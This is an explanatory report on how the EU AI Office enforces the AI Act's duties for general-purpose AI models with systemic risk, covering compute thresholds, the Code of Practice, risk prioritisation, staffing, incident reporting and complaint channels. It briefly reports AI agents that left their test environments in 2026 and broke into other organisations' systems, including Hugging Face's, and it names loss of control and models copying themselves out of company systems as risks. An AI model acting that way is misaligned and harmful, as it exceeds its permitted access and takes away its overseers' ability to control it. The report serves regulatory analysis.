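# How regulators enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

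## Which models and duties the rules cover, and who enforces them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V places duties on the companies that make the models underlying those products. One model can be used in thousands of products from different companies, so a flaw in it can affect all of them, and the companies that build the products often cannot see or fix it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to investigate model makers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. The Commission's AI Office does this work.

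### General-purpose models, providers and systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. Large language models are the standard example. The definition contains no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and "training compute" is the total number used in training. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, typically takes about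 10^23 FLOP.

The definition overrides the rule of thumb. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it, while a smaller model is general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly competent. The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the Act when enforcing it, but they do not bind companies, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

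The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. It can be based anywhere, so an American or Chinese company that offers a model to European customers is a provider too. It can also offer the model through any channel, such as a download, an online interface for programmers or its own app. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and very few adaptations use that much.

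Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it must be able to spread at scale along the chain from model to product. The first condition fits help with building a biological weapon well, because weak models give little such help, but it fits discrimination less well, because weak models discriminate too. Yet the definition names fundamental rights, so a reading that excluded discrimination entirely would be hard to reconcile with the text.

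### The compute threshold

Under Article 51, a model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways. It can have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are hard to measure and harder to predict before training, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and must do so when technical progress requires it. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. In early 2025, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimated that training at that scale cost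 tens of millions of euros and that a handful of companies were doing it.

For an ordinary dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a short formula gives the approximate compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to learn from it. Take 15 trillion tokens of text and two sizes of model:

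- 100 billion parameters: 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24, just below the line.
- 200 billion parameters: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25, above it.

A provider can instead estimate computation from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would cross the threshold in a little over three weeks.

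The smaller model in the example could still cross the threshold, because the count is cumulative. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular everything that updates its parameters. Fine-tuning after the main training run counts. By that rule, so does reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts if the data is not publicly accessible, even for samples the developer discards: a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts all 100. Another 2 × 10^24 operations on such later stages would bring the 100-billion-parameter model to 1.1 × 10^25, and the presumption would then apply. Safety testing does not count, and neither do failed experiments that contribute only to the engineers'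 knowledge.

Two features of the counting rules leave gaps. First, the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a provider that reports training compute of 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Second, when a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, a process called distillation, the compute used to train the large model need not count toward the small model's total, although much of the small model's ability comes from that training. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The threshold is an easily applied first filter, and the Commission has the power to designate models below it so that it can cover those the filter misses.

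### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before they meet the threshold, because they allocate computing capacity long before a large training run. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total computation before the run starts and, if the estimate passes 10^25, to notify then. The provider gives the estimate to two significant figures in the notification and explains how it was calculated. The AI Office can therefore know of a model months before its release.

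When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the useful evidence concerns the model's capabilities, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, along with details such as architecture, training data and expected tool use. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time, so the standard changes as those models improve. A model slightly over 10^25 may therefore have a fair case once the leading models are far beyond that level. The provider cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to contain.

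The duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even if the provider contests its classification. They end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the provider's arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the provider. Acceptance is provisional, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially.

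The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The European Commission also mentions test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools, so a relatively small model with very many users could qualify. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the Commission must publish and update a list of all models with systemic risk.

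### What providers must do

The duties come in two layers, with a rule on representation between them.

- Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give downstream providers (the companies that build AI systems on the model) the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.
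- Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before it places a model on the market.
- Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

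Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, but they lose the exemption once a model is classed as posing systemic risk. They lose it because a provider can no longer withdraw a model or stop users from removing its safeguards after anyone can download it, so the provider has to do most of the work on risk before release.

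Article 55 is short and leaves much open, including how thorough an evaluation must be and who decides whether a risk is low enough. The Code of Practice fills in many of these gaps.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Independent experts wrote the Code, with comments from around a thousand interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. The Commission and the European AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

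Signing the Code is voluntary and doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity, the status under which a regulator has to assume compliance until it has evidence to the contrary. Harmonised European standards would give companies that status, and the Code is a stopgap until such standards exist. The Act originally allowed the Commission to formally approve a code, giving it general validity across the EU. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, removed that power. Its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives the codes' "limited legal effect" as a reason.

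The Commission has undertaken to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a widely used guide to the Act, concludes that complaints and alerts from others may matter more if the Commission monitors signatories less broadly and trusts them more.

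The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It announced that choice three weeks after the Code was published (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta did not sign any chapter. According to TechInformed, Meta found the Code too restrictive, while xAI criticized the rest of it for "overreach". None of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list.

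Companies that have not signed the Code have the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that they meet them. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which a company compares its own measures with those in the Code and explains the differences. In practice, this makes the Code a basis for comparison even for Meta, which has not signed it. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. For xAI, this applies to transparency and copyright, the two chapters it declined.

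### Why the Commission enforces, and what changed in 2026

The EU usually leaves the enforcement of product rules to national authorities, and *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the Act as a hybrid in which the member states and the Commission share the work. But Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" Chapter V (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). The Act's recitals justify this by the expertise that the EU can pool centrally. The case is strong because a handful of companies make these models, each model reaches all 27 countries at once, and few national regulators could assemble a team able to test one. With 27 separate enforcers, a company might also face conflicting orders about a single model. National authorities can still ask the Commission to use its powers when they need that for their own work.

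National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's share. The AI Office now has exclusive charge of systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, and of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. If OpenAI offers a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If an unrelated recruitment firm builds a tool for screening applicants on the same model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises only the model. Discrimination in hiring can therefore be a matter for the national authority, the AI Office or both.

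The AI Office also gained new powers over the systems it supervises. Under Articles 75a to 75d, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and make a company's promises legally binding. When dealing with a model provider as such, the Commission still relies on the older Articles 91 to 93 and 101, which give it no right to enter premises.

The amended Act also requires that the AI Office have adequate resources, but it sets no figure. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

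### The dates and the order of enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could decide which models posed systemic risk, but it could not compel or punish anyone. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms, did not change the dates for models. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a version released in 2026 from an older run would appear to keep the August 2027 deadline.

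Enforcement starts with information, which the AI Office gets from notifications, the Model Reports in which signatories of the Code describe their risk work, incident reports, alerts from the scientific panel, requests from national authorities and complaints from downstream providers. If something looks wrong, the AI Office normally begins with informal exchanges with the provider, known as technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "a first tool of choice". If these are not enough, the Commission can formally demand documents and answers under Article 91, and then evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93, it can require changes and, at the extreme, make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine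 the provider under Article 101. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers in Articles 91 to 93 as designed to escalate, but the Future of Life Institute interprets the power to fine as independent of them, so that the Commission could fine a provider for a breach without first going through every step.

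## Choosing which risks and companies to examine first

The AI Office can't examine every risk of every model at once, so it has to decide where to begin. Much of its information comes from providers' own risk assessments. For providers that have signed the Code of Practice, the Code determines what those assessments cover.

### How a provider identifies systemic risks

The final text of the Code's safety chapter calls for an open-ended search for risks and lists four that every signatory must assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the text.

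The provider starts its search from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and sexual images of children. The provider lists the risks of these types that its model could pose, drawing on published research, incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

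It then checks the listed risks against the features that make a risk systemic. Three are essential and come from the Act's definition: a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant effect on the EU market and the ability to spread at scale. Six others make a risk more likely to be systemic. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its number of users, take effect quickly, set off other risks, be hard to undo, or allow a few people to cause disproportionate harm.

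The provider also looks at where each risk comes from, which the Code divides into what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the conditions in which people use it. For instance, a model that can write attack code is more dangerous if it has internet access and nobody reviews its actions. The Code's list of harmful tendencies includes "discriminatory bias", deception, and making things up.

Whatever the search turns up, a signatory must assess these four risks:

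- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it easier to develop or use such weapons, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software weaknesses automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

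For every risk it identifies, a signatory to the Code writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must also define measurable tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It may use other criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Code does not require it to test for risks it has not identified.

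### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Discrimination was originally on the compulsory list. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), written by the independent experts who chaired the drafting, listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic, including "large-scale discrimination". Their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, had five compulsory risks and kept discrimination, but limited it to illegal discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies. One of its examples was a model that passes a discriminatory pattern on to many products.

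The chairs presented the third draft on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). It kept only the current four risks compulsory and moved discrimination to an optional list, along with privacy, freedom of expression and sexual images of children.

The drafters explained in the draft that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws were a better place to address these risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital rights group CDT Europe, quotes this explanation and identifies a legal argument behind the change, which is that discrimination fails the first condition of the Act's definition because weaker models discriminate too. There was also a practical argument that a Code focused on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks would be easier to follow, since many companies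 already had safety frameworks built around them. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that a participant in a workshop on the draft spoke of reducing the requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation.

The change drew two open letters within weeks. The Act's lead negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, calling the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and objecting that the draft presented mandatory duties as voluntary, Fortune (2025) reported. In the other letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), digital rights, children's rights and AI policy groups pointed out that all but one of the company frameworks cited in support of the draft made no meaningful attempt to address human rights. This answers the practical argument well, since current company practice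 can't establish what the law requires.

CDT gave the most detailed answer to the argument that other laws already cover such risks. A hiring tool shows the problem with that argument. A recruitment firm might build a program for screening applicants on a model that undervalues applicants from a minority. Hiring tools count as high-risk under the AI Act, so the firm must manage risks to fundamental rights. But that duty covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by giving users information, and the firm can't retrain the model. The Act's duty to check training data for bias applies to the model's provider only if it also provides the hiring tool. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments that cover fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Ada Lovelace Institute,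 a British research institute, compared models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle built around them.

The argument from other laws has weakened since March 2025. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the Act's main protections against a biased hiring tool are not yet in force.

The legal argument is harder to answer. The negotiators held that a model's reach alone can make a systemic risk significant. But reach is part of a separate condition in the definition, and a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT had a more promising reply in research on dialect prejudice, which found that as language models became larger, they understood African-American English better but could also become more prejudiced against its speakers. A sceptic can still object that growing with capability doesn't make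 a risk specific to it, and only the Court of Justice could settle the point.

The final Code, published in July 2025, partly reversed that change. Discrimination is still not among the four compulsory risks, but signatories must now draw on it, along with the other examples, when they compile their first list. They can then drop it if they conclude that it lacks one of the essential features. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show the AI Office on request that they followed the Code. The office therefore doesn't have to test a model before asking a signatory why it dropped discrimination. The compulsory risk of harmful manipulation also covers some discrimination, because the Code's description of it includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion.

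The Code doesn't determine what the Act means by systemic risk. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office wrote that the term must have the same meaning for all providers, including those that don't sign, and that its guidelines might be a better place for the list of systemic risks. The Commission could therefore treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk under Article 55, even though the Code leaves it off the compulsory list. This is less likely, at least for companies that signed, because the Commission has undertaken to focus on whether they keep to the Code.

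Other critics thought the compulsory list included too much. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected that the third draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk", including loss of control. CDT (2024) had earlier criticised the first draft for favouring "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over already documented harms to rights. This criticism has since become weaker for cyber offence and loss of control, because in July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and experts told Soares that the incident illustrated both risks. The incident doesn't show how often models discriminate, so that part of CDT's case stands.

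### Ranking a cyber risk against a hiring risk

The Code sets out how providers should assess risks, but not which risks the AI Office should examine first. Six criteria can help the Office decide.

The Act defines risk as a combination of severity and likelihood. The Code uses reach and reversibility, among other features, to recognise a systemic risk.

The quality of the evidence is harder to use, because weak evidence may mean that a risk is small or that nobody has looked properly. The Code therefore endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Providers' choices also affect the evidence. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI cautiously counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model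 could have done the task. A company that counted refusals as failures would make its model look less capable and therefore safer, and its results would not be comparable with OpenAI's.

The last criterion is whether people outside the company and the regulator can check for the risk. A researcher can send job applications to a public chatbot and compare the answers, but normally can't test a version without safeguards or read a company's internal results. Training data can be just as hard to inspect, because most of it is not open. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues note that researchers found sexual images of children in LAION-5B, a large collection of images used for training, only because that collection was open.

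In an invented cyber case, a new model might allow unskilled attackers to shut down hospital networks. In an invented hiring case, a widely used model that many recruitment firms build on ranks applicants from a minority lower. The scores below are illustrative and run from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest reason to examine the risk first.

| Criterion | Cyber risk | Hiring risk |
|---|---|---|
| Severity for those affected | 5 | 3 |
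| Reach | 3 | 5 |
| Difficulty of reversing the harm | 4 | 3 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 5 |
| Quality of the evidence | 3 | 4 |
| Only the regulator can check | 5 | 2 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **23** | **22** |
| **Total, severity and reversibility count double** | **32** | **28** |
| **Total, likelihood and evidence count double** | **29** | **31** |

The two cases are almost level with equal weights. A regulator that cares most about severe and permanent harm would examine the cyber risk first, while one that cares most about likely and well-documented harm would start with the hiring risk. The Code's first draft leaned toward prioritizing severity, since its drafters wanted stricter measures for "more significant risks or uncertain risks of severe harm". CDT's criticism of that draft leaned toward prioritizing likely and well-documented harm. Much of the dispute over the Code's list is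 about these weights, so better measurement alone won't resolve it.

Changing a single score can also change the ranking. The hiring risk gets 2 on the last criterion because outsiders can test for bias through a public interface. If the suspected cause lies in unpublished training data, a score of 4 would be fairer, and the hiring risk would then lead 24 to 23 even with equal weights.

Adding up scores has a more basic flaw. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, which comes to 15 in both cases, but a five-point scale compresses the differences. An attack that closes hospitals across a country could be thousands of times worse than one unfair rejection, though a biased model could cause a very large number of rejections. Comparing the risks properly would require estimating how many people each would affect and how badly. For the cyber risk, those estimates would be very rough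 because there are few past cases.

The AI Office also has to consider the resources each step would take. A thorough cyber evaluation needs specialists and deep access to the model, while writing to a company to ask why it dropped discrimination from its list of risks needs neither. The office could reasonably put the cyber risk first and still send the letter the same day.

### How many people the AI Office has

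Published counts of the enforcement staff differ mainly because they cover different groups. The 145 people Soares reported work across all six teams of the AI Office. The two teams most relevant to enforcement, regulation and compliance (34) and AI safety (38), together have 72 people, about half the total.

Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the nonprofit SaferAI, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36 for the unit that would use the new powers. Each figure is close to the size of a single team. Touzet was probably referring to the regulation and compliance team, and Stan to the AI safety team, since a summary of the article attaches the figure to "the evaluation unit". Fewer than 40 people, then, probably have the technical job of assessing models. About as many lawyers and policy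 staff work alongside them, though not all of them work on models.

The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter called for far more staff in a statement published with the final text. They wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 implementing the Act as a whole. The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Even if all 38 extra posts that the Commission has proposed went to the two enforcement teams, they would have 110 people, 50 short of Pour Demain's figure. The new staff will also spend part of their time on the AI systems that the AI Office now supervises. These counts leave out evaluators under contract, who add some capacity.

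Besides money, regulators need people who can test the most advanced models, but these people are scarce and AI companies want them too. The drafters pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models but has no power to enforce rules. It hired researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government rates and deciding quickly. The drafters urged the Commission to change its hiring rules to allow a similar approach.

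How thoroughly the safety team's 38 people can examine each company depends on how many companies they have to cover. The drafters assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk models. The team would have seven or eight people per provider if there were five, and two or three if there were 15. The drafters also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, which would be too many for the team to examine each one closely.

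### Whether to concentrate on a few companies

Touzet argued from these numbers that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. New dangerous capabilities are likely to appear in those models first, and a flaw found early can be fixed before other companies reach the same level. Touzet suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because neither had yet produced a visible "warning shot".

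SaferAI was also one of the organisations behind an open letter of July 2026, in which researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depended on the Commission imposing penalties where appropriate. The timing was awkward because the Commission had just announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and President Trump had threatened the EU over it. Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years, and wanted the appeal to be public before the first decisions.

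Experience with the Digital Services Act offers some evidence that early action can have an effect well before any penalty. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for large platforms in 2023, and against several other companies later. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. According to Lawfare, platforms that might have treated the law as a formality took it more seriously once they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings. This is one commentator's reading and is hard to test.

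The argument against concentrating on the most capable models is that less capable ones can also do great harm. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. Judging by DeepSeek's statements, R1 used too little compute to reach the threshold, but it performed about as well as some leading models and spread quickly. Outside testers found harmful bias in it, and several European data protection authorities opened investigations. The Commission could designate such a model because of its number of users, but an office that examined only the largest developers might never consider doing so.

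The choice of companies also affects which risks get attention. If the AI Office examines only the most advanced models, and considers only the risks that come from what is new about them, it will mostly find weapons, cyber and control risks, and rarely discrimination. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted the Commission to publish enforcement priorities that limit the systemic-risk duties to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That would make the workload manageable, but it would turn the disputed reading of the Act into enforcement policy for every company, including those that never signed the Code.

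The AI Office can avoid much of this conflict by separating resource-intensive work from simpler work. Only a few companies can receive a full technical evaluation, and it makes sense to choose those with the most capable models. A basic request for information can go to many more. Lawfare suggests sending one to every signatory of the Code, so that gaps are found before they become accepted practice. Including companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, would cover the providers the AI Office knows least about. If the request also asked how each company had dealt with discrimination, the office could compare the answers to decide which models to examine more closely.

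## How problems come to the regulator's attention

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that made it. Complaints, whistleblowers' reports and alerts from the scientific panel can fill some of the gaps. These channels had their first hard test in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at several companies left their test environments and got into other organisations' computers.

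### What providers tell the AI Office

Compliance dialogues are the least formal channel. No rule sets what a provider must say or when, and the AI Office doesn't have to act afterwards. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a French-language article from September 2026, the Commission was using such contacts to ask OpenAI and other leading developers how they planned to change the techniques that keep their models under control. A company can raise a problem this way before it knows whether the law requires a report, but the office learns only what the company chooses to tell it.

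The Model Report is more demanding, though only signatories of the Code have to write one. It describes the model, the risks the provider identified, the tests and safeguards, and the reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. Signatories must give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the office believes the provider is acting in good faith and has received an interim report. Signatories update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines their case that the risk is acceptable.

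The AI Office doesn't approve Model Reports, so providers don't have to wait for its response before releasing a model. A provider that has dropped discrimination from its list of risks also won't analyse it in the report.

### When an incident is serious enough to report

Article 55 requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Act gives no number of days. The Code does, and it adds cybersecurity breaches to the list. The time runs from the moment the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

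- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of the company's systems;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The first report can be incomplete, covering what the provider knows so far about the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and its own response. The provider then updates it at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission also expects providers to log relevant information continuously, because evidence of what led to an incident is easily overwritten or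 lost before anyone notices the incident.

Receiving a report doesn't oblige the AI Office to investigate. It can ask questions, open a formal inquiry or file the document.

These rules are hard to apply to discrimination. If a model ranks minority applicants lower and recruiters rely on it, the result may well breach EU equality law, and the 15-day limit would apply. But there may be nobody able to recognise the breach and so start the 15-day period. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, the recruitment firm sees only its own applicants, and the model's provider may see neither. A biased ranking can therefore run for years before anyone collects enough cases to see the pattern, whereas the victim of a cyberattack complains within days.

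### The scientific panel and its alerts

The scientific panel is meant to notice what providers miss or leave out. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, caps it at 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of them. The Commission announced the first 60 on 1 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The Commission's list shows 49 members who are nationals of these countries, one more than the minimum. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Other members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, one of the experts who chaired the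 drafting of the Code.

Members sit in a personal capacity. They can't work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The rule covers an expert's own contracts but not their employer's. Marius Hobbhahn, for instance, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for AI developers. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove many of the people who know how to test these models, so the regulation relies on disclosure, and the secretariat is responsible for managing conflicts.

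Any member of the scientific panel can start preparing a qualified alert. Under Article 90, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. A simple majority of all members must support it, which means 31 votes if every seat is filled.

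The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or require changes. If it will do none of these, it must close the alert. It can ask for more evidence first, and the two weeks then start when it receives the answer. Before acting, it informs the European AI Board.

The panel is less independent in practice than its power to issue alerts suggests. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre supply its secretariat. Members are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no payment for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. If the panel needs documents from a provider, a third of the members must back the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. Only the member leading the task and the designated contributors may read the documents. An alert about a problem the office has overlooked would therefore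 rest largely on unpaid work and public evidence.

The panel held a special meeting with Commission vice-president Virkkunen on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. Its second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first in person. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members discussed their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, weapons, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". Discrimination would presumably fall under the last heading. Members had also contributed questions to the formal requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

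Neither the account of that meeting nor the Commission's page on the panel mentions a qualified alert. The panel could have issued one without announcing it, since the regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations but not of its alerts. It may also have had little reason to issue one, because an alert is meant to draw the AI Office's attention to something, and the office already knew about the year's big incidents. Alerts should matter more for a model below the compute threshold, or for a harm that no company has an interest in reporting.

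### Complaints and whistleblowers

The three remaining channels differ mainly in who may use them and what they may complain about.

| | Downstream provider's complaint | Public complaint tool | Whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can use it** | A company whose AI system is built on the model | Any person or organisation | People with a professional link to a provider or to a company using AI |
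| **Subject** | A model provider's breach of Articles 53 to 55 | A breach involving an AI system that the AI Office alone supervises | Possible violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust |
| **Required content** | The provider's contact point, the facts, the rules in question, the reasons, and why the sender qualifies | The country and a detailed description | No set content beyond the suspected violation |
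| **Anonymous** | No | No | Yes |
| **Time limit for the AI Office** | None | None | 7 working days to acknowledge, 14 to say whether it is competent, 3 months (exceptionally 6) for feedback |

Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the form they must sign and send. The Commission promises to examine complaints, keep them confidential and tell senders if their complaints are ineligible, but does not promise to investigate or report a result. Complainants must also give their names and may depend on the model they are complaining about, so many downstream providers will probably prefer to switch suppliers quietly.

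Members of the public can't file a complaint about a model provider's duties. The European Commission limits the public complaints tool to AI systems and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Consumers and public interest groups can use the tool because a complainant needs no professional connection to the company, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes in its comparison of the tools. But a rights group might test a model through its public interface and find that it marks down job applicants with foreign names. If the group wants to argue that the model's provider neglected a systemic risk, it can't use either complaints channel. It can write to the AI Office or to members of the scientific panel, or try to persuade a recruitment firm to complain.

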